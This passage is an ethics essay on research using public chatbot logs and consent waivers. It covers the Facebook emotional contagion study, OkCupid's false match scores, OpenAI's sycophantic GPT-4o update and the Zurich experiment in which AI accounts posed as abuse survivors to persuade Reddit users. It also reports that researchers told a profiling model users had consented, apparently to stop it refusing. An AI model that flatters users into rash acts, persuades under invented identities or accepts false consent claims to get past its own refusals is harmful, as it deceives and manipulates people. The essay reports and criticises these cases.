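WildChat replaces every IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that stays the same each time the address appears. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that researchers might use these codes to link one user's conversations, but wrote that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation back to an individual. That claim was too confident, because someone who is anonymous in one conversation may be identifiable from fifty, especially now that language models can combine details from many conversations. Hashes of the older type of IP address can also be reversed unless the team mixed in a secret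 value first. There are only about 4.3 billion of these addresses, so a computer can hash every one and look for a match.

Later researchers did link conversations. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a public tool for searching WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, lists studying particular users' habits among the tool's uses. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that more than a third of over 500,000 English conversations in WildChat involved fiction, much of it erotic. They sorted heavy users into types, such as "infinite story demanders", and compared this kind of reading to watching pornography. They also printed several of one user's prompts word for word, with dates and times. The story is an innocent one about time travel, but someone who clicked "OK" to get free access to ChatGPT probably didn't imagine literary scholars discussing their drafts.

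Antoniak and Walsh also worked on a later paper, *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026), which was more careful with users' words but went further in linking prompts that seemed to come from the same person. The researchers noticed nearly identical story prompts coming from different IP addresses. They suspected that one person was often behind several addresses, so they merged the addresses into 2,604 "inferred users". If they were right, this partly undid the protection that some people had gained by hiding their address.

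The team discussed this in its ethics statement. It paraphrased its examples and didn't try to identify anyone. It also released only labels and ID numbers, so other researchers have to get the text from WildChat. If WildChat deletes a conversation at a user's request, researchers who download the text afterwards won't get it. Releasing only labels and ID numbers is a good way to keep withdrawn datasets from staying in use.

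Deshmukh and colleagues also decided that they didn't need IRB review, because the users had no reasonable expectation of privacy and the team never interacted with them. That is probably the right reading of the Common Rule for the users, though someone outside the team should have made the decision. Their reasoning is less convincing for the relatives and coworkers whom users mention, since those people never gave up any privacy.

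In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used both collections to measure whether people abandon a conversation after a chatbot refuses a request. Kireyev concedes that users agreed to public release but "did not specifically anticipate downstream causal-inference research". The paper therefore reports statistics for large groups, though it also quotes a few short excerpts from prompts. Anyone with a search tool for the dataset may be able to use an excerpt to find the full conversation.

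The licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M forbids researchers to infer sensitive personal data. Chen had sorted the dataset's messages by subjects such as health and self-harm, and it wasn't clear whether the licence allowed this. Chen asked the licensor on October 6, 2026, and didn't claim in the meantime that the licence covered the work. This was unusually candid, but Chen asked only two days before submitting the paper and should have asked before the analysis.

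Chen's ethics statement also lists four breaches of the study's own rules. In one, an AI coding assistant displayed snippets of users' messages while helping with the analysis, which sent the text to the assistant's provider, Anthropic. The rules required the text to stay on a single machine. Any researcher who uses such an assistant could easily make the same mistake.

The best defence of these studies is that, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out, outsiders without public logs would have to rely on company reports they can't verify. Researchers also can't go back and ask WildChat's users for permission, because the users left no contact details. But this argument supports having the dataset more than it supports any particular use of it.

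Under the Common Rule's better test, people can give "broad consent" to future research on their identifiable data, but the description they read must be full enough that a reasonable person would expect the kind of study that follows. Counting jailbreaks in WildChat would probably pass, but following someone's sexual fantasies or despair across months of conversations probably wouldn't. The next team to offer a free chatbot could fix much of this problem by adding a sentence to the consent box: "Researchers may link your conversations and study your health, mood or sexual interests."

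### An example: looking for suicidal crisis in public logs

Suppose a university team wants to search a public dataset for messages that show signs of suicidal crisis, and to see how the chatbot replied.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is a poor choice for the team. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, so a message about suicide may be a test of the chatbot's safeguards. The dataset's licence is also a problem. ShareChat contains only conversations that people were willing to show others. WildChat is closer to ordinary use, but its public version leaves out conversations that moderation tools flagged as toxic, and these may include many that the team needs. The team would have to apply for the full version.

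None of these datasets can show how common suicidal crisis is among chatbot users in general, so the team should study only how the chatbot responded. If the team mainly wants to test current models, it may not need to publish anyone's real words. When Huang and colleagues showed seven people pairs of real and rewritten messages, the participants picked the real one only 29% of the time for the most natural rewrites.

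The team should then ask its IRB to confirm whether the study needs review and tell the board whether it plans to link users' conversations. The team shouldn't link them unless the research question requires it.

Next, the team has to decide who will read the messages. In Chen's study, nobody read the text flagged for self-harm, which respected users' privacy but meant that nobody checked whether the flags were right. The team's own study needs that check because most of the flags could be false alarms. In an invented but plausible example, one message in 2,000 comes from a person in crisis, and a classifier catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 400 of the 500 real cases and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Reporting every flagged message as a real case would exaggerate the problem about twentyfold. Many of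 the false alarms would probably be fiction.

So a few people have to read some of the messages, but only a sample. Two or three readers could work with a clinician, on a secure machine with no AI assistant or outside service connected to it. They should read messages that the classifier flagged and some that it nearly flagged. Picking unflagged messages at random would be impractical, because only about one in 10,000 would be a missed case. The readers should also remove duplicates, since public logs are full of copied prompts. In Chen's data, 61% of the harassment messages set aside for a final check repeated a prompt from the earlier files.

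The team should report totals for large groups and illustrate them with invented messages, without quoting even a short phrase from a real one. It shouldn't follow Deshmukh and colleagues in publishing a list of conversation IDs with labels. That works well for story prompts, but here the list would be a public index of people who may have been suicidal. The team could share the list privately with researchers whose own ethics board has approved their study.

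People who read the conversations may want to help someone whose message alarms them. With WildChat they usually couldn't, because they would have only old text and a scrambled IP address. They could perhaps identify a few people from details in the text, but in most cases they shouldn't try. The message may be years old or part of a story, and a stranger's call could reveal a secret to the person's family or result in police coming to their home.

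A recent message with a name and a specific plan would be different. The protocol should specify in advance who decides what to do, and the readers should tell that person and the dataset's maintainers the same day. The maintainers can remove the identifying details, and if they run the chatbot, they may still have the original IP address.

Researchers have a better chance of helping people who donate their chat histories, because they start with a way to contact each donor. A team that collects histories to study suicidal crises should keep donors' contact details until it has finished reading the conversations, and have a clinician ready to call a donor if needed. If nobody will read the conversations for six months, the team should state this in the consent form, so that no one donates in the hope that someone will notice that they need help.

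## When consent may be waived: the Facebook emotional contagion experiment

Researchers can't go back and ask WildChat's users about a new study. When they plan an experiment, they can usually ask people first, but sometimes asking would spoil the result. A review board can then grant a consent waiver, which is permission to do a study without some or all of the elements of informed consent. The most debated case is an experiment in which Facebook, without review by any board, altered users' news feeds to see whether the users' own posts changed.

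### The five conditions

Under section 46.116(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a board can waive consent only if it finds, and records, that a study meets five conditions:

1. The study poses no more than minimal risk to the people in it.
2. The researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable private information, they couldn't practicably do it with the identities removed.
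4. Going without consent won't harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
5. The researchers will tell people more afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

The condition about identities is fairly new. The older regulations that HHS was applying in 2012 contained only the other four.

Boards have to interpret the word "practicably" most often. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) tells its researchers that consent may be impracticable if asking for it would make the study impossible or threaten its scientific validity. Extra work or expense is a much weaker reason for a waiver.

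A board can also approve an alteration, which keeps the consent process but omits some information, such as the hypothesis. This is often better than a waiver because someone who is told "we will change something about your feed and explain it later" can still refuse.

### What Facebook did

For one week in January 2012, Facebook filtered the news feeds of 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at the time. They wanted to know whether emotions can spread through text alone, between people who aren't talking to each other. Earlier studies of social networks had found only correlations, and some researchers suspected the reverse, that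 reading about friends' happy lives makes people feel worse.

Facebook chose participants at random from people who used the site in English. A word-counting program labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the matching list. In one experiment, Facebook withheld some of the positive posts by a person's friends from that person's feed. In a parallel experiment, it withheld some of the negative ones. Each time the person loaded the feed, Facebook had a 10% to 90% chance of leaving out each such post, depending on the person's user ID. The post stayed on the friend's own page and might appear in the feed later. Facebook didn't interfere with private messages.

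Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The share differed between the two control groups because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% contained a negative one. The appropriate control for someone who lost 10% of positive posts was therefore someone who lost 4.68% of all posts.

Software then counted the emotional words in the participants' own status updates.

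| What Facebook withheld | Share of positive words in participants' updates | Share of negative words | Total words written, relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' positive posts | Down 0.1 percentage points | Up 0.04 points | 96.7% |
| Friends' negative posts | Up 0.06 points | Down 0.07 points | 99.7% |

These effects are tiny. The roughly 620,000 participants who posted that week wrote about 200 words each, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word for every five people. That drop is about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ.

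Changed words don't prove a changed mood either. As the psychologist Tal Yarkoni points out in *In defense of Facebook* (2014), someone whose friends are grieving may keep good news to themselves out of tact, without feeling any sadder. But the study could also have missed harm, because its word counts left out the roughly 69,000 people who wrote nothing all week, which would include anyone the experiment had made too miserable to post.

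### The data policy as consent

Kramer and colleagues wrote that no researcher had seen the text of any post, because software sorted the posts. They argued that the study was therefore consistent with the data policy all users accept when they join, and they described this acceptance as "constituting informed consent for this research".

Agreeing to Facebook's data use policy wasn't informed consent in the Common Rule's sense. Someone who had clicked through the policy years earlier didn't know that they were in a study during one week of January 2012, or what it was for, and had no chance to refuse. The statistician Thomas Lumley, whom Gelman (2014) quotes, suggested settling the matter by surveying users on whether they believed they had agreed to this sort of thing. He bet that they would say no, quite likely emphatically.

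Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to review the study. In a statement quoted in Know Your Meme's *Facebook Emotional Contagion Experiment*, the university said that Hancock was not "directly engaged in human research" because Facebook had done the research independently and he had seen only results, never data about identifiable people. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the study, and two of them were at Cornell. The design mattered more to the participants than who handled the data afterwards, because it determined what Facebook did to them. Levine, in *what the Facebook mood experiment says about current research ethics*, also thinks Cornell should have reviewed the study, since nobody could know beforehand how strongly it would affect users.

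Some people thought that a board had approved the study. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for *PNAS*, told The Atlantic that the authors had said so, according to Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment*. Yarkoni believed the same when he defended the study, as he explained in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* (2014). Approval would have meant that the board had weighed the study's risks, which a board does not do when it declines to review a study.

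In July 2014 *PNAS* published an editorial expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper without retracting it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Verma (2014) noted that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to. Verma still found it a "matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of getting consent and letting people opt out.

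Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused, and Facebook later set up its internal review panel. The outcry may also have done some damage. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, some researchers believe that companies kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them.

### Would the study have qualified for a waiver?

If Cornell's board had taken on the study, Hancock could have asked it to waive consent. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued soon after the outcry, in *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment*, that a board could properly have granted the waiver. It is easy to believe that the study met some of the conditions for one.

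The experiment could have met today's condition on identifiable information with little difficulty. Facebook had to know which accounts to alter, but the researchers needed only word counts for the analysis.

The researchers could also have easily met the debriefing condition. Facebook could have put a notice in each participant's feed the following week, explaining what it had changed and offering to delete their data. Most participants who heard about the experiment probably heard about it from the news, more than two years later.

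Whether the study was practicable without a waiver depends on how much Facebook would have had to disclose. Users who knew that Facebook was hiding their friends' happy posts might have gone looking for them, which would have ruined the experiment. But Facebook could have asked users whether they were willing to join experiments on their feeds over the coming year, without giving details, and picked participants from those who agreed. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the findings might not have applied to everyone, but the comparison between the groups would still have been fair. Under the practicability condition, a board should therefore have allowed an alteration of consent at most.

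The condition on rights and welfare is harder to judge. Facebook already decided which posts people saw, and nobody had a right to a particular feed. The main right users lost was the right to refuse, which every waiver takes away. The experiment could also have affected their friends' welfare. A woman who posted that her father had died might have heard from fewer people than usual because Facebook had hidden the post from some of her friends. Probably few of her friends were in the experiment, and they could still see the post on her page. But she wasn't a participant, and nobody measured what happened to people like her.

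### Minimal risk among 689,003 people

The best reason to call the risk minimal is that Facebook was already constantly adjusting its feed, and sad posts are an ordinary part of using the site. The results support this view, but a review board would have had to decide before seeing them.

Even after a study is over, a tiny average effect doesn't rule out serious effects on a few people. Nearly everyone might feel nothing while someone already close to despair gets much worse. The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry* (2014) reports that the privacy activist Lauren Weinstein wondered on Twitter whether the experiment had killed anyone. There is no evidence that it did, but the researchers only counted words, so they had no way of finding out.

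If the experiment had badly affected one user in 100,000, a rate chosen only for illustration, about seven people would have been affected. The number would be one or two if the only users at risk were those shown fewer positive posts, roughly a quarter of the total. Nobody could have spotted them in the results, because even if seven people in one group had doubled their share of negative words, the group's average would have risen by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

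The legal definition of minimal risk doesn't help much with large studies, because it compares one person's expected harm with that of daily life. A one-in-100,000 risk of harm may well qualify as minimal whether a study has ten participants or ten million, although the larger study would be expected to hurt a hundred people. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to take part, who bears only their own risk, but a board or a company is responsible for all the participants.

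Boards also have to interpret "daily life". The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization* interprets it as the life of an average person in the general population. This stops researchers from arguing that a little more misery is normal for people who are already depressed. A board would still have to ask how the study might affect such people. Kramer and colleagues don't mention trying to exclude them, or excluding teenagers, who could join Facebook at 13.

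The paper also links emotions to physical health and estimates that even its smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook, which makes the effects harder to dismiss as trivial. An effect that would matter for public health if it were permanent and reached everyone can still be harmless for one week. But researchers who expect a finding to matter for public health should be slow to assume that running the experiment carries no risk.

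A board could have reduced the expected harm by asking for fewer participants. A standard calculation suggests that 40,000 people per group, or 160,000 in all, would have given an 80% chance of detecting each of the two main effects. At the assumed rate of harm, the expected number of serious cases would have fallen from seven to one or two. The smaller study would probably have missed the weaker effects, and nobody knew in advance how large any effect would be. The board could therefore have let Facebook expand the experiment in stages, checking at each stage for people who had abruptly stopped posting.

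### Meyer's defence of A/B tests

Companies routinely run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by giving each to a random share of users. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), Meyer argues that people who find this more suspicious than giving everyone one untested version are under an "A/B illusion". Meyer and Chabris point out in *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us* that Facebook's original service was itself a new way of sharing emotional information, with unknown effects on mood.

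Their example is a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if they knew what colleagues of the same age were saving. She could put that information in every employee's letter or in nobody's, and few people would object. If she puts it in a random half of the letters, she finds out whether it works, and every employee still gets a letter that she could have sent to everyone.

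Observational studies had reached opposite conclusions about how friends' posts affect Facebook users. Some suggested that cheerful posts made users feel worse about their own lives, and others that gloomy posts made users gloomy too. Meyer (2015) argues in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* that it would have been irresponsible for Facebook to ignore this evidence and keep running an untested feed.

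Meyer's defence covers only low-risk tests of how a practice affects the people already subject to it, and only when asking for consent would spoil the result. She also wants people with less of a stake in the study to review it first. In a *Nature* article written with five other ethicists and signed by 28 more, she argued that the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have sought a board's review and debriefed users. She does not think every practice deserves a test. If Facebook were tilting its feed to swing an election, for example, the right response would be to stop it rather than measure how well it worked.

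Critics worried about how companies would use the argument. The law professor Ryan Calo replied that knowing some A/B tests are acceptable doesn't settle which ones are, and that firms sometimes experiment to get more money out of their customers. Meyer answered that she had never proposed leaving that judgement to the researcher alone. Mary Gray, who studies technology and society, pointed to the people harmed by past experiments. Meyer replied that if a group is vulnerable, imposing an untested practice on all of them should be as worrying as experimenting on them.

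The argument is strongest when a company could reasonably give either version to everyone, as with the retirement letters. It is weaker for the Facebook experiment. Kramer and colleagues present the study as one of Facebook's many tests of what users find engaging, but few users would accept a feed that permanently hid up to 90% of their friends' happy posts.

### Do people object to experiments, or to what is in them?

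Meyer later tested whether the illusion exists. In one study from *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019), participants read about a hospital director trying to prevent deadly infections. Some read that the director had safety precautions printed on the back of doctors' badges, others that the director put them on posters, and a third group that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

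In the four studies where the team analysed people's reasons, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that patients hadn't given consent or received notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although nobody had consented to the policy either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. An experiment might give people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert but 60% will object to the experiment, even if none of them dislike experiments. Some of the 2019 figures fit this well. In a scenario about retirement plans, 19.4% objected to each policy and 36.8% to the experiment, slightly less than the sum of the two. When Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios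 on this basis, the aversion to experiments disappeared.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the experiment still scored lower on average than the policy each person liked less. About 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. However, 37% ranked the experiment best of the three.

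So a sizeable minority do seem to dislike experiments as such, and outrage alone doesn't show that a study was wrong. But the participants were reacting to short stories about mostly harmless policies. People who were angry with Facebook may have had no illusion and just objected to a company hiding their friends' posts to see whether it affected their emotions.

### OkCupid's false match scores

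OkCupid's experiment is easier to judge. According to Meyer, the company revealed in 2014 that it had briefly presented some people to each other as good matches when its algorithm rated them as bad ones. It wanted to compare the algorithm with the power of suggestion, since people might have got on well because the site had told them they would.

Facebook had withheld posts, whereas OkCupid gave its users false information about how well they matched with other people, which is what they had come to the site to find out. Dietvorst and colleagues see the lying as the problem, and it would have been just as objectionable if OkCupid had given every bad match a high score.

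Meyer and Chabris point out that OkCupid had been sending people on dates since it started without knowing whether its algorithm worked. That is a good reason to test the algorithm, but not to lie to users about their match scores. OkCupid could have hidden the scores from some pairs. If good matches among these pairs still talked for longer than bad ones, the algorithm had some predictive value. If good matches who saw their score talked for longer than good matches who didn't, suggestion also had an effect. False scores were necessary only to find out how much suggestion could improve a bad match, and a review board might reasonably have decided that learning this didn't justify deceiving anyone.

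### The GPT-4o update that users liked

AI companies run the same kind of test on chatbots, usually outside the Common Rule and without research review. Reviewing every A/B test would be impossible. Microsoft alone runs 100,000 a year, according to Kohavi and co-authors, and such tests often change details like the colour or shape of something on a screen. A new personality for a chatbot deserves more attention, because people ask chatbots for advice about their lives.

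OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a frank account of how such a test can mislead. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

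During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, it tried the new version with a small number of users, and their ratings, preferences between answers and use of the chatbot suggested that they liked it. Its automated tests also looked mostly good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

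The user test was badly suited to finding this fault because people often like flattery, so they could rate a model more highly for the behaviour that made it harmful. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

If OpenAI had needed an outside reviewer's permission to run that small test without consent, a good reviewer would have asked what harm from a new personality would look like and which of the planned measurements would reveal it. None of the measurements clearly would have, so the reviewer could have required a sycophancy test first, using invented users who were angry, grieving or about to do something rash. The reviewer could also have asked OpenAI to treat the testers' doubts as a warning and to follow some volunteers for several weeks.

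The reviewer should probably have refused a full waiver. People can rate a chatbot well when they know it is a trial version, as long as nobody tells them what has changed. OpenAI has since said it plans to add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some releases, which is close to the alteration of consent a board might have approved. Debriefing would also have been simple. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI could have told the people in the test that their version had agreed too readily and that they might want to reconsider any decision it had encouraged.

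Even a well-designed small test can miss rare harms. If 10,000 people try a new version and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the statistical "rule of three". Among 100 million users, that would be 30,000 people. A company therefore has to keep looking for harm after the release, when enough people are using the new version for rare harms to be detected.

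A research reviewer would have had no say over the release, which exposed far more people than the test did. Meyer's argument is most persuasive here. If a company needs permission to try a new personality on a few thousand users but not to release it to everyone, the easiest way to comply is to skip the trial. The most useful reviewer for GPT-4o would have been someone outside the company who could hear the expert testers' doubts and delay the launch. OpenAI has promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release, but it has not promised to let anyone outside the company make that decision.

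## Testing covert AI persuasion: the Reddit experiment and its alternatives

For four months from November 2024, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum without telling its members. They wanted to know whether AI can change people's minds in a real debate, where nobody knows they are in a study. Facebook's experiment had only changed which of their friends' posts people saw, whereas the Zurich researchers used AI to argue with people directly, and many of their accounts used false identities.

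The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost four million members. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that shift their view, and the researchers used deltas to measure persuasion.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers, who have kept their names out of public view, described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*:

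1. A model screened out new posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023.
2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In the personalised condition, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
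3. The models drafted 16 replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the reply, and a semi-automated account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

The team replied to 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%. People's direct replies on the forum earned one about 3% of the time.

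Press reports gave larger numbers than the abstract. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. Reddit later let the forum's moderators release an archive of the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, counted 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads in that archive, or about one per thread, so repeat comments under the same post explain little of the gap. The abstract instead seems to leave out about 450 threads. The researchers wrote it while the experiment was still running, and the archive covers five forums, so some of those threads may have been posted later or in forums the abstract didn't cover.

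Many of the comments used made-up personal histories. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A language model that Jaidka and Ahmed used to analyze the archive labeled 43% of the comments as containing a first-person identity claim.

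The researchers also told their profiling model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. The users had done neither. The sentence was probably there to stop the model from refusing to profile strangers. A team that has to claim false consent to get a model to process people's data should probably obtain their actual consent.

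### A review that didn't bind anyone

The Reddit experiment was one of four proposed studies that a University of Zurich ethics committee saw in April 2024, and the only one with AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee knew that the study would put chatbots in "online forums and subreddits", as the university described it in a Washington Post report archived by the AI Incident Database. It is less clear whether anyone told the committee that the chatbots might pose as abuse survivors.

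The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers told participants nothing beforehand and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. The committee's assessments aren't legally binding, so they were free not to follow its advice. In their abstract, they describe the study as approved by the committee but don't mention this advice.

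The moderators complained that the team had added personalisation after the review without going back to the committee, The Decoder reported. An American board would have had to approve that change first. The lead researcher then left the university in September 2024, two months before the experiment began. The university told Swissinfo that none of its researchers or students were working on the project when it ran, which would mean that a study with its ethics approval took place outside the university. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but didn't know whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

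The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after finishing data collection, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The moderators also wanted the university to block publication. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the university replied that it had no power to do so and that blocking publication would be disproportionate, because the project had produced important insights and "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal".

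Reddit hadn't known about the experiment either. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, improved its automated detection. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The university began an internal investigation, and its ethics committee promised to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before future experiments. As of December 2026, neither the university nor Reddit appears to have announced how the investigation or the legal demands ended.

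### The defence and the waiver conditions

The researchers had a serious argument for concealing the AI. They told the moderators that disclosing it "would have rendered the study unfeasible". Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to take part, and people who know they are being watched may behave differently. Someone using AI to manipulate an election could do so without the targets' knowledge. The team had also picked a forum whose members ask strangers to change their minds, and said it had read every comment before posting it.

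An American review board can waive consent only if a study meets five conditions, and the Reddit experiment would have had trouble with each of them, starting with minimal risk. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, thought having the AI pose as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from being classed as low-risk. Someone who shares their own story with an AI posing as a fellow survivor is unknowingly disclosing it to researchers.

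Human checking didn't solve this problem. The researchers insisted that none of the comments "advocate for harmful positions", according to another press report in the AI Incident Database. But The Decoder describes a comment arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. Either the checker missed it or the team had a narrow idea of harm.

Consent was also more practicable than the researchers claimed. They were right that labelling each comment would have affected the results. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were persuaded more. But like Facebook, the team could have asked people in advance, in this case whether they would accept some unlabelled AI replies over the next few months.

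If guesses about a user's ethnicity and politics count as identifiable information, the profiling makes the condition on such information hard to meet, because the researchers could have tested AI persuasion without those guesses, as they did in the generic treatment.

Unlike Facebook, which had never promised anyone a particular feed, r/ChangeMyView had a rule against undisclosed AI, so its members had good reason to believe they were arguing with people.

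Hurst would have required the researchers to debrief participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers contacted the moderators as part of a planned disclosure. But the public notice came from the moderators more than a month later and addressed the whole forum. A woman who had changed her mind because of an invented survivor's story would have had to check a list of account names against her old threads to find out.

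### Do the flaws weaken the case for the study?

Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics." The researchers argued that the importance of what they would learn justified breaking the rules, so their justification depends on how much they could have learned from the experiment.

Profiling users to personalise replies was the most intrusive part of the Reddit experiment, and the researchers learned very little from it. With roughly 160 posts in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 13 percentage points or more between personalised and generic replies. The observed gap was 1.2 points, and confirming a difference that small would take more than 15,000 posts per condition.

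The comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks. The team compared the best of 16 AI drafts with whatever forum members wrote, including hurried comments, instead of randomly assigning posts to human writers. The researchers checked that quick replies didn't explain the result, and found that the AI's personalised replies beat 98% of experienced users. But those users chose which posts to answer, while the AI got its posts at random.

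Dropping the deleted posts removed 55% of the sample. If posters who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, this inflated the success rate. Assuming the three conditions were about the same size, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. Counting every deleted post as a failure would lower the overall rate from about 15% to 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human rate, so AI probably had some advantage.

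A delta may not show a lasting change of mind, and some of the posters may have been bots themselves. The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. If a comment changed someone's mind about sexual violence, the reason could have been its argument or its invented account of a rape. The experiment had no condition in which the AI had to be honest about itself, so these effects can't be separated.

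The study did show that AI comments could earn deltas on a busy forum for months without users complaining that the comments looked like AI. This is useful, but it falls far short of the evidence on targeted propaganda that might have supported an exception to the usual rules.

### Asking the moderators

Hurst compares an online forum to a school. A researcher asks a school's administration before running a study there, because the administration is responsible for the people in the school. Hurst thinks the Zurich team needed the moderators' authorisation for the same reason. The moderators might have been willing to help with a different study. One of them told Retraction Watch that they are "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who ask first, and that they objected to manipulating members rather than to observing them.

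Moderators also have reason to consider harm to the community as a whole, rather than to any single participant, which review boards often leave out. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether r/ChangeMyView could still do its job if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. That harm would remain even if every participant forgave the researchers.

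Moderators are usually volunteers, and they can't consent for anyone else. They may also refuse a study because it would embarrass them. For an experiment that intervenes in a forum, an ethics board should normally require the moderators' permission as well as the members' consent. It should waive the moderators' permission when they are the ones under study, for example in an investigation of whether they abuse their power.

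*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) shows how researchers can keep some secrecy with an organiser's cooperation. The team tested how AI-written papers would fare in peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the agreement of the conference leadership and the workshop organisers. Reviewers knew that a few of the submissions were AI-written but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any that might be. The team withdrew all its papers afterwards.

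A similar notice on r/ChangeMyView could have invited posters to sign up. If AI replies really earn deltas 17% of the time and human ones 3%, about 70 posts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The notice might have led members to accuse one another of being bots. That would have harmed the forum, so the moderators should have been the ones to decide whether to accept the risk.

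### Persuasion experiments with consent

Researchers can test AI persuasion without entering live debates. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, according to Retraction Watch. In such tests, models write replies to old posts, and paid raters can judge them alongside the replies people wrote at the time. Nobody deceives the original posters, although they haven't agreed to the use of their posts. The main weakness is that raters are judging whether an argument would persuade someone else, and they may favor a reply that wouldn't have changed the poster's mind.

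Recruited participants can report changes in their own opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 consenting people converse by text with either an AI or a human persuader. Participants weren't told which they had, but the researchers didn't need to invent a life story for the AI. A university committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, approved the research.

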